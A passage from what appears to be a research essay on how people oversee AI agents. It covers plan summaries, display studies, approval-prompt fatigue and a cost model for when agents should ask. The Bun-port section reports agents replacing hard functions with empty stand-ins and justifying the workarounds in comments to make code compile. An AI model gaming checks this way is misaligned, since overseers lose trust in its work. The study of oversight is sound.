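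Their example is the Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. To carry a block across a room, it plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger will think that the tucking is unnecessary. The person's model lacks three facts:

1. moving requires a tucked arm;
2. moving requires crouching;
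3. tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The first fact is enough to explain the plan. Once the person knows it, they can't think of a cheaper plan that would work. In general, if π is the robot's plan and M the person's model after the explanation, the explanation is complete when

cost of π in M = cost of the cheapest plan in M

The paper's algorithm looks for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. It can leave out every other error in the person's model.

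But the shortest explanation can fail when the person learns more. If they later learn the second fact but not the third, the plan will seem wrong again because the robot appears to move without crouching. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define explanations that no further correction can overturn. In the Fetch example, such an explanation needs two facts instead of one.

A good explanation of why the agent made a choice often won't tell Ana whether the agent's plan fits hers. If she asks why the agent chose a venue on the edge of town, "the central one has no lift" may be a complete explanation, but it doesn't help her decide how much to spend on travel.

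She may also know too little even when she needs no explanation of the plan. Suppose she wrongly believes the deposit is refundable, and the agent's venue is the best choice either way. The plan already makes sense to her, so the shortest complete explanation is empty. But she could then move the workshop to another week and lose €2,000. The refund terms affect what she should do next, even though they don't change whether the agent's plan is good.

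The two methods also require different knowledge. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the person's model, in the same format as its own, but acknowledge that in practice the robot would have to learn that model. With a must-and-may summary, the agent doesn't need to know what Ana believes, because she can compare the conditions with her own plans if she knows them well enough.

Later work keeps the basic idea but loosens some of it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as a change to the person's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that there can be several shortest explanations, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) removes some facts from the robot's model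 and uses the simplified versions to explain why a plan that follows the user's advice is impossible.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) probably comes closest to what Ana needs. In its approach, the user adds constraints by asking questions. She might ask, "Why not a venue without a deposit?" The agent could then plan under that restriction and show her what would change. It wouldn't have to guess what she believes, and she could raise a concern that was new to it. But she can't ask about the deposit unless she knows there is one.

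### Layers written by language models

Today's agents rarely have a hierarchy in which someone has listed the conditions of every step. They make up many of their steps as they go, and language models both run the agents and write the summaries. Such a summary may be structured like the planners' hierarchies without the same guarantee.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a display of this kind for developers who want to know why a group of agents failed at a task. It has three layers adapted from activity theory, a framework for describing human work. In the paper's example, holding a volunteer event is an activity, coordinating the volunteers is an action, and sending an e-mail is an operation.

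The top layer of the display is a table of the plans the agents tried. It lists the actions in each plan, which agents worked on them, where the agents made progress, and whether each action was completed, failed or never started. Clicking a stretch of progress opens a list of the operations, with a short description of each result. The original log is one level below that.

The logs alone don't contain all of this information. DiLLS gets some of it by prompting the agents to report on their own plans and progress, so the top layer is partly the agents' opinion of their own work. DiLLS also adds summaries of the operations afterwards.

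Sheng and colleagues tested the display with 12 developers. Each developer had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed task with DiLLS and 20 minutes to diagnose another with a plain chronological log. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, and the agents belonged to Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs four others. The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The difference was largest for unworkable plans and for planned actions that the agents had skipped, which are hard to notice without an overview.

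The developers also agreed with each other more often when they used DiLLS. Three of them reviewed each task with each tool. With DiLLS, 58% of the failures were reported by all three, compared with 20% with the log. Their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log.

These results show that layers help people find things to report, but are weaker evidence that the reports were right. Sheng and colleagues asked the developers for evidence but had no list of the true failures to check the reports against. Three people who read the same summary may agree because it is accurate or because it misleads them all in the same way, and they would feel more confident in both cases. The participants were also developers looking for faults in tasks they knew had failed, whereas Ana would be reading about a plan that seems to be going well.

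One developer used the lower layers to check the agents' claim of progress. The agents had revised their plan and marked the new attempt as progress, but as far as she could see, they had again found a web address and failed to get the information they needed from it. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had judged their progress without fully accounting for the earlier attempts. She could catch the error because she had both the progress label and a log to check it against.

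Designers of such displays must decide how much to open at once. Clement and colleagues calculated how many messages and how much data programs would need to exchange summaries of a large plan, with ten levels and three branches at each step, where a solution lies five levels down. Sending one step at a time took 363 messages and about 1 megabyte. Sending everything took 3 messages but 246 megabytes. Sending two levels at a time took 9 messages and about 3 megabytes, and was fastest under most realistic conditions. People read much more slowly than programs, but they also lose time clicking through single lines and scrolling past details they don't need. When Ana opens the catering line, the display should probably show her the menus and their prices together.

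### Missing lines

An omission is harder for a developer to catch than a misleading label, because there is no text to question. If a generated summary doesn't mention a deposit, Ana can't tell whether there is no deposit or the model left it out. From a must-and-may summary that didn't mention one, she could infer that no refinement involves a deposit, as long as someone had listed the conditions of the detailed steps correctly.

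Even a small chance of omitting each step adds up over several steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of dropping any given step that matters to Ana, independently of the others. The agent's plan has four public steps, so the chance that the summary leaves out at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If the model writes a detailed summary and then condenses it into a top layer, with the same chance of omission each time, this rises to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Real omissions are unlikely to be independent, since a model that treats deposits as routine may leave out all of them.

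Layers help with this only if the top one gives Ana a reason to look further. The deposit may be in the log, but if the top layer reads "venue arranged", she probably won't look for it. A top layer can leave out the venue's name and the terms of the contract, but it should still say that the agent may make a payment it can't get back.

Developers can limit omissions by basing the summary on a record of what the agent did. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the record of a finished task into a diagram of connected steps. It matches the agent's recorded tool calls to known types of operation. A language model then builds the diagram from those operations, and a program checks that every step the diagram refers to exists and that each step's output suits the next step. If the check fails, the model gets one more try.

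This makes it harder for the model to invent a step. It helps less with omissions, because the model still decides which operations the diagram needs. If it leaves out a step whose result a later step uses, the diagram may show a broken connection. But nothing in the agent's plan uses the result of sending 60 invitations, so a diagram without them could pass the check. Steps like this, at the end of a chain, are often the ones that affect other people. The check's limits are consistent with a study by Wu and colleagues, in which participants successfully validated the agents' work mainly when they compared several sources of evidence instead of relying on one.

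It would be safer to let the model write the prose and have ordinary software fill in the facts people need for their plans to mesh. The agent's call to a payment service includes the amount, and an invitation it sends includes a recipient and usually a date. A program can copy these details into the summary without judging whether they are interesting, so Ana would see the €2,000 even if the model would have left it out as routine. The program would still miss whatever isn't in the calls or messages, such as a refund policy on the venue's website.

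This works for steps the agent has already taken or spelled out, but not for steps it hasn't thought of yet. If a language model writes "venue and catering, €4,000–5,000" before the agent has looked at any menus, the upper figure is a forecast. Ana can make it reliable by giving the agent a card with a €5,000 limit. The agent then can't spend more than that, whatever the summary omits, so she can safely book €5,000 worth of flights, although the limit doesn't ensure that the agent will arrange lunch.

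## Does seeing the plan help people catch mistakes?

Ana could read the agent's whole plan instead of a summary and correct it before the agent acts, but this would help only if she noticed the plan's mistakes. Since 2025, several research groups have varied how much of an agent's plan people see, or let them edit it, and checked which mistakes they caught.

The question is older than language models. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists situation awareness, complacency and trust among the classical concerns of automation research. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Complacency is the habit of no longer checking a machine that usually works. Researchers on human–robot teams later distinguished three things an operator can be shown: what a robot is doing, why, and what will probably happen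 as a result, including how uncertain that forecast is. The recent experiments with AI agents mostly showed people steps and sometimes reasons, but rarely uncertainty.

### Six errands

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research studies, did six everyday errands with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations behind those of 2026, and worked in a simulation, so no real money was at stake.

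For each errand, the agent wrote a plan of numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action, such as a request to book a flight. In the planning stage, some participants could add, delete, reword and split steps, while the others had to accept the plan as written. In the execution stage, some saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, ask for a different one or specify one themselves, while the others let the agent proceed on its own. Combining these options gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

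The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning that the plan covered the whole task with all the necessary details. Three errands began with a plan rated 5 and three with a flawed plan. The last four columns of the table show how often each group's errands ended in the correct result.

| Errand | Average plan rating, unedited → edited | No involvement | Edited the plan | Checked the actions | Did both |
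|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

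Letting people edit the plan significantly raised the success rate for the currency exchange and lowered it for the alarms. Checking the actions raised it for the trip to Japan. No other difference in success rate was statistically significant, including the differences between the averages.

Participants who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked actions reported more effort. People were less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in, but no better at judging whether the agent had got that stage right.

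### Why a flawed plan can look sound

He and colleagues asked the participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted this trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan with a lower rating. In all four groups, trust was calibrated about half the time, which is what a person would score by trusting all six original plans. The paper's figures imply that, in the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the sound ones. Reading the plans seems to have given them almost no help in telling the two apart.

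In the currency errand, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan puts both transactions under one main step, in a sensible order, with a confirmation after each. But the agent takes only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. In the group with no involvement, 89% of people trusted this plan and nobody got the right result.

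That plan contains nothing false, but it fails because of how the software carries it out. The participants knew about this only from a short tutorial. To fix the plan, they had to split its main step in two, and most of those who could have done so didn't.

The other flawed plans had similar faults. In the credit card plan, the user identified a card by its last five digits, but no step looked up the full number. The repair plan ended with a step to notify the user. The agent had no suitable action for this step, so it filed the repair request a second time.

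He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were plausible. They had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. Someone who only compares such a plan with the request can overlook a missing or unworkable step. To notice one, they have to imagine the agent carrying out each line, which takes almost as much thought as making the plan.

The measure of trust is weak, though, because it compares people's trust with the plan's rating, not with what happened. The flawed credit card plan still led to the correct result 78% of the time without any user involvement, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The plan for Japan had a perfect rating, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. The flaws were also unusually hard to see for anyone who didn't know the software, so Ana might be better at catching a wrong date in a plan.

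People found it easier to judge the execution than the plan. In the group with no involvement, 11% distrusted the plan for the currency exchange, but 48% distrusted its execution. The rest still trusted the agent, even though it had done only one of the two things they asked for.

### How editing made good plans worse

All three sound plans had lower average ratings after participants could edit them. The alarm errand was affected most, with its success rate falling from 95% when participants weren't involved to 75% when they could edit the plan but not check the actions. When He and colleagues left out the plans that had got worse in editing, the 75% rose to 94%, so the edits probably caused most of the drop.

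Participants couldn't see what their edits would do, because the interface didn't show which action a step would become. They used the delete button 394 times, more than twice as often as the button for adding a step, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. In the alarm plan, the step for getting the alarm setting information contains the time and days. A participant might delete it because it looks redundant, leaving the agent without those details. Deletions like this probably contributed to the lower ratings.

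People who are given an edit button may also think the plan needs editing. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, although half the plans were fine. If Ana deleted "check when they are available" because it seemed too obvious to mention, the agent might reserve a room without checking the date.

Checking the actions did less harm, perhaps because an action is more specific than a step. In the Japan trip task, the user could compare the itinerary the agent had picked with the places they had asked to visit. More than three-quarters of the people who checked the actions still got a wrong result.

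Reviewing a plan can't reveal mistakes that the agent makes only when carrying it out. The result was wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was rated 5, nearly always because the agent filled in the wrong details for an action or failed to produce a valid one. Current agents probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

### Simulated users and real ones

Microsoft's Magentic-UI lets users edit a web-browsing agent's plan before the agent starts, take over the browser while it is working, and approve consequential actions.

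*Magentic-UI* (2025) includes a test on 162 GAIA questions in which a language model played the user. The simulated user could comment on the plan and help when the agents got stuck. In one version it was a more capable model than the agents, and in another it was equally capable but had extra information about the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of Magentic-UI and two similar systems, Cocoa and CowPilot, found better performance with a user involved than with the agent alone.

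A test with simulated users can show that agents benefit from advice by someone who knows more, but not that a person would notice when advice was needed. The language model simulating the user reads every line of a plan each time, whereas Ana may be distracted by a phone call with a speaker.

There is some evidence from real people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that users of Cocoa, which lets a person and an agent plan and carry out work together, spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction. They also cite Collaborative Gym, a test in which working with an agent improved results for both simulated and real users, but communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users.

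Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then watched 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, use Magentic-UI. Each ran three tasks at the same time: adding a pizza to an online order, listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium in 10 of 12. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

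Many of these errors were small decisions by the agent. In six of the aquarium attempts, it couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

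The interface displayed the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots throughout. Participants found the text repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Checking a finished task

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next compared three shorter displays, which they made by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged whether the agent's answer to a question was correct.

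- A flowchart showed the main actions in order.
- A text with citations justified the answer and linked to screenshots.
- A specification listed what a correct answer required and which of these requirements the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave the right verdict 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. When the answer was right, the figures were 92%, 83% and 100%. Participants also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per question compared with about six and a half for each of the others. Each display came with its own questions, which may explain part of the difference.

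The participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task reasonably, much as they would have themselves. Suppose Ana sees a flowchart with the steps "search for venues", "compare prices" and "reserve a room". She would have no objection to it, even if the agent had searched for rooms too small for her 60 guests. A list of assumptions that included "40 seats" would give her a much better chance of catching the mistake.

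But some participants found the specification hard to follow without the order of events, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other displays. On average, participants ranked Magentic-UI's detailed original display as the most helpful for checking an answer, although they liked it least overall.

The researchers therefore built a new interface that put the requirements and assumptions back into the context of the agent's work, and tried it with 12 people. They reported effects as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With it, participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65) but were hardly more accurate (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one without the interface (*g* = 0.85). With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate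 gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying.

Wu and colleagues had better results with Trace2Flow, their tool that turns the record of a finished task into a diagram. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed tasks that contained an error, either by the agent or in the original request. They understood the work better and caught more errors with the diagram than without it. Some of these errors were hard or impossible to see in the final output. The diagram led people to check how the agent had worked, when they might otherwise have checked only the result.

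The participants then did a related task by adapting either the diagram or the earlier request. The two methods didn't differ significantly in success, time or perceived difficulty. People tended to prefer the diagram if they had used workflow software before or needed to make only small changes. So a diagram may help people check an agent's work even if it has no advantage for giving the agent more work.

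### Watching while the agent works

A review afterwards comes too late for Ana's deposit. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and 10 said they often watched the agent to catch errors. One stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the running record hard to understand, and watching it often felt like a waste of time.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window next to the agent's. It reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions that the user may want to review. Sixteen people made a web application and a video, with and without Sidecar. They spent 13% of their waiting time on unrelated activities with it, compared with 35% without it. With Sidecar, they also noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product.

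Participants' mental workload also rose, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about the agent's next moves were more useful than suggestions about moves many steps ahead. Participants became aware of more decisions, but the study didn't plant errors for them to find, so it doesn't show whether they caught more mistakes.

### When more reasoning goes with lower scores

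An agent can also show its reasons, often as a reasoning trace, the text a language model produces before answering. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested how such traces affect people. They gave 559 participants ten logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and an AI chat to consult. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. The AI got only five of the ten questions right, so people had to disagree with it to do well.

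| Group | Average score out of 10 | Own estimate of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 |

The group with the full trace did significantly worse than the others. Pu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that long traces can impair performance and leave people's self-assessment uncalibrated. All three groups estimated their scores at about 8, so people with the full trace failed to notice that they had done worse, but the trace didn't make them think they had done better.

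In every group, people's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Participants were more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer of their own than in a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 56–59% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

The length of the trace may not be the only cause of the lower scores. The answer-only and summary groups used GPT-5, which doesn't show its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. They chose questions on which both models performed equally well, but the models may not have been equally helpful with participants' follow-up questions. The button that delayed the answer was another difference. The summary and answer-only groups are a fairer comparison because they used the same model. The summary didn't improve scores, but it raised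 trust in the AI from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. For example, Ana could decide what she is willing to pay for a room before she opens the agent's comparison of venues. About a fifth of the people with full traces, and somewhat more of those with summaries, said they worked this way without being asked. But the group that got a delayed answer had the lowest scores, even though the delay was meant to encourage people to think for themselves, so a delay alone is probably not enough.

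Findings also differ on how readable full traces are. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated traces from DeepSeek R1 the least interpretable of four kinds of explanation. Fernandes and colleagues' participants, however, found full traces about as useful as summaries and no more tiring. Participants in the 2025 study had to evaluate the traces, whereas someone solving a logic question can skim a trace and still find it helpful.

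### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people saw, when they saw it and what the researchers measured.

| Study | What people saw | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Steps and actions | Before and during the work | Trust no better calibrated; effects on success depended on the errand |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, hand-made displays | Steps, evidence, or requirements and assumptions | After | Most errors caught with requirements and assumptions |
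| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | Requirements and assumptions in context | After | Faster, hardly more accurate, more confident when wrong |
| Wu and colleagues | Diagram of the steps | After | Better understanding, more errors caught |
| Pu and colleagues | The agent's decisions | During | More gaps in instructions noticed, higher workload |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Reasons | Before or with the answer | Lower scores with full traces, no gain from summaries |

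The findings conflict most clearly on diagrams. A diagram helped participants in Wu and colleagues' study, but the flowchart came last in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison. One reason is that Wu and colleagues compared their diagram with no diagram, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with other aids, and their participants always had access to the full record. The kind of error probably matters too. A diagram can show that the agent left out a step or took one it shouldn't have, but it is much less likely to show that the agent did the right step badly, for example by reading only the top of a web page.

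People with more AI experience don't seem to be much better at catching mistakes. The technology workers who tried Magentic-UI missed many errors. In He and colleagues' study, experience with language models had no significant correlation with success, and people with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether to trust the execution (*r* = −0.195). Knowing the subject may help more. For example, a parent who goes to the aquarium every month would probably notice a made-up price for children.

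The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. Extra information about an agent's work often changed how people felt about it, including their trust and confidence, but it improved their accuracy much less reliably. If a company chose the display that users said they liked or trusted most, those users could still catch no more errors than before.

Researchers have tested showing the agent's uncertainty the least, although the little evidence so far looks promising. The specification in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison came closest, as it listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements it hadn't met. One participant ranked it highest because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays suggested more confidence than the work justified.

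In most of these experiments, people had to judge whether a plan or an answer was correct. Ana also has to judge whether the agent's plan fits her own, which may be easier. A person checking an aquarium price has to find the real price, but Ana already knows the dates in her programme. If she has announced the 12th and reads "room reserved for 13 May", she can see the conflict without reconstructing the agent's search. None of the studies gave participants a subplan of their own that the agent's had to mesh with, so how often people catch such conflicts is unknown.

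## When is there more of the plan than a person can check?

In the experiments on plan displays, people had at most a few tasks to check and time set aside for checking them. Some users now give agents far more work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner, the only engineer supervising the work, set up about 50 workflows in which many agents carried out tasks and other agents reviewed the results. Up to 64 agents ran at a time, and they finished in 11 days in May 2026.

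If a careful reader gets through 500 lines an hour, which is an assumption, reading the original alone would take about 1,070 hours, but 11 days contain only 264. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about another 2,000 hours. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so Sumner would have needed more than two and a half hours to read one minute's output.

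Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making its product look good. But Anthropic also reports that individual developers at the company ported ten code packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, within about a month.

### What Sumner checked instead

Sumner put much of his own attention into the instructions. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read the resulting guide and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Throughout the port, at least two reviewing agents examined each writing agent's changes. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to look for faults.

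When something went wrong, Sumner corrected the instructions instead of the code. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, for example, they began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and adding long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner also had an unusually good way to test the result. Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they could run on both the old version and the new one, and they make about a million separate checks. He merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had made sure that none were being skipped. He read a lot of the code, but far from all of it.

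The tests check what Bun does for the programs that rely on it and mostly ignore how it does it, so they cover roughly the public part of the agents' work. Even so, the tests missed 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one instruction ran in every build of the old program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get. Someone comparing the two texts could easily have missed this, so more time for reading might not have helped much.

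Ana has no such tests for her workshop. She can check that total spending is under €10,000 and that the invitations match her programme without reading through the agent's steps. But these checks cover only what she has thought of, and checking the total is too late once the agent has paid the deposit. Sumner, by contrast, could have discarded the new code at any time before merging it and lost only his time and about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

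### How checking fails

People often stop checking well before they run out of hours. Psychologists have studied several reasons for this since the 1940s.

People's attention lapses when they watch something for a long time. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Within the first half-hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. Ana would face a similar task if she watched the agent's running record for one wrong date among hundreds of correct lines.

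People can also rely too much on automation that is usually right. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called this "misuse" in a 1997 paper, and it is the reason Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias. If the agent has made 200 correct bookings, Ana would waste effort by checking the next one as closely as the first. But she would be wrong to extend the same trust to a contract with a cancellation clause, which is unlike anything the agent has handled for her before.

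People also habituate, which means they respond less and less to something that keeps recurring. Richard Thompson and William Spencer set out the features of habituation in 1966. If the fiftieth approval prompt looks like the previous 49, Ana may click "allow" before she has taken in what she is approving. An over-reliant user may instead read the prompt and believe that the agent has good reasons. Rarer or more varied prompts could help the habituated user, but they wouldn't give the over-reliant one any reason to doubt the agent.

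### Fifty prompts later

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, although most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never have run. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

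Habituation could explain this fall, but so could tiredness or growing trust in the agent. People who get through 50 prompts in a session may also be hastier from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. Real users protecting their own files might do better, but they would have to do several times better to catch even half of such commands.

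Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision differs with experience, using data from before automatic checking became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

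Anthropic attributes this to users changing how they supervise. Users who approve each step can object at the approval prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they give up the prompts, they have to step in while the agent is working. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

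However, the comparison doesn't show that individuals changed. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the beginning.

Longer tasks seem to get less human attention per step. Among organisations that build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may not have asked at the right moments.

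### A minute at a time

Supervision can also break down when an agent works for only a minute or two. In the trial of Sidecar, the chat window that lists an agent's decisions, the typical wait lasted about 75 seconds. Pu and colleagues found that people left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it.

In the interviews before the trial, users said they couldn't predict how long they would have to wait, so they didn't know what else to start. Eleven of the 12 said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They still had to supervise the agent while they were away, because it could finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. One participant in the trial said, "your vigilance is everywhere." Four said they sometimes ran several agents at once, which gives them more to keep track of.

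Participants' median rating of mental demand was 5 out of 7 with Sidecar and 2.5 without it. Sidecar showed them 112 decisions and suggestions in all, and they opened 45. Many also said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main window, so watching Sidecar partly replaced watching the code.

One designer did not need Sidecar's notes about algorithms, because she had deliberately left the algorithms to the agent, but she wanted to know where the agent got the spacing and the font. A list of decisions would take less effort to check if it left out choices the user had already delegated.

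### Three times the changes, half again as many reviewers

A company can add reviewers, but perhaps not quickly enough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted to double engineers' output with AI within a year. He measured output by the number of code changes each engineer got merged into the shared code. The study covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

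By April 2026, the average developer proposed about twice as many changes as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all changes to AI. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

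Of every 100 changes in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 changes for every 100 in the earlier period, and 99 of them had no human review. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, about 211 compared with 89, but the agents' output had grown faster. Much of the extra reviewing was approval without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

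Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. But He, Agarwal and colleagues point out that such measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The missing human reviews may have added little, or the harm from losing them may not be visible yet.

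The company's unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories also made it a favourable place to try this. Ana has no colleagues who could handle half of her approval prompts.

### What a prompt is worth if nobody reads it

The ask-or-act rule compares the expected loss from not asking, *p* × *L*, with the cost of interrupting, *c*. It assumes that a user who is asked about a bad step always notices that it is bad. Let *d* be the chance that she does. The agent should then ask when

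*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

For the deposit, *p* × *L* was €200 and *c* was €5. If Ana reads carefully and *d* is 0.9, the prompt saves €180 on average, which is well worth the interruption. If she clicks through almost everything and *d* is 0.02, it saves only €4, less than *c*, so the agent shouldn't ask. The prompt is worth showing only if *d* is above 0.025.

At the testers' detection rates, the deposit prompt would still be worthwhile, saving €34 early in a session and €10 after 50 prompts. A prompt about a step with an expected loss of €50 would save €8.50 early in a session but only €2.50 after 50 prompts, which is less than the prompt costs.

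Since *d* tends to fall as prompts accumulate, an added prompt can also reduce the value of the others. Suppose the agent has been asking Ana only about the deposit, then adds prompts for 49 smaller steps, each with an expected loss of €10. At *d* = 0.9, each new prompt saves €9 and costs €5, so each looks worthwhile. But suppose having 50 prompts lowers *d* to 0.1 for all of them.

| | Deposit prompt only | 50 prompts if *d* stayed at 0.9 | 50 prompts with *d* at 0.1 |
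|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on the deposit | €180 | €180 | €20 |
| Saved on the other 49 steps | €0 | €441 | €49 |
| Cost of interruptions | €5 | €250 | €250 |
| Net benefit | €175 | €371 | −€181 |

An agent that judges each prompt separately would expect the result in the third column and get the one in the fourth. To avoid this, it would have to count the expected fall in *d* for the other prompts as one of the disadvantages of each new prompt.

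Fifty prompts that Ana clicks without reading would benefit her less than one prompt that she reads, even if each click costs her only 10 cents. The 50 prompts would cost €5 and save €69 at *d* = 0.1, for a net benefit of €64, compared with €175 for the single prompt. Measuring only how much time prompts take can therefore make a bad arrangement look efficient.

### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. The agent could ask Ana to approve only the deposit, the catering order and the invitations, but she would then give up her veto over the other steps. The testers' results suggest this would help, but probably not enough on its own, since they missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

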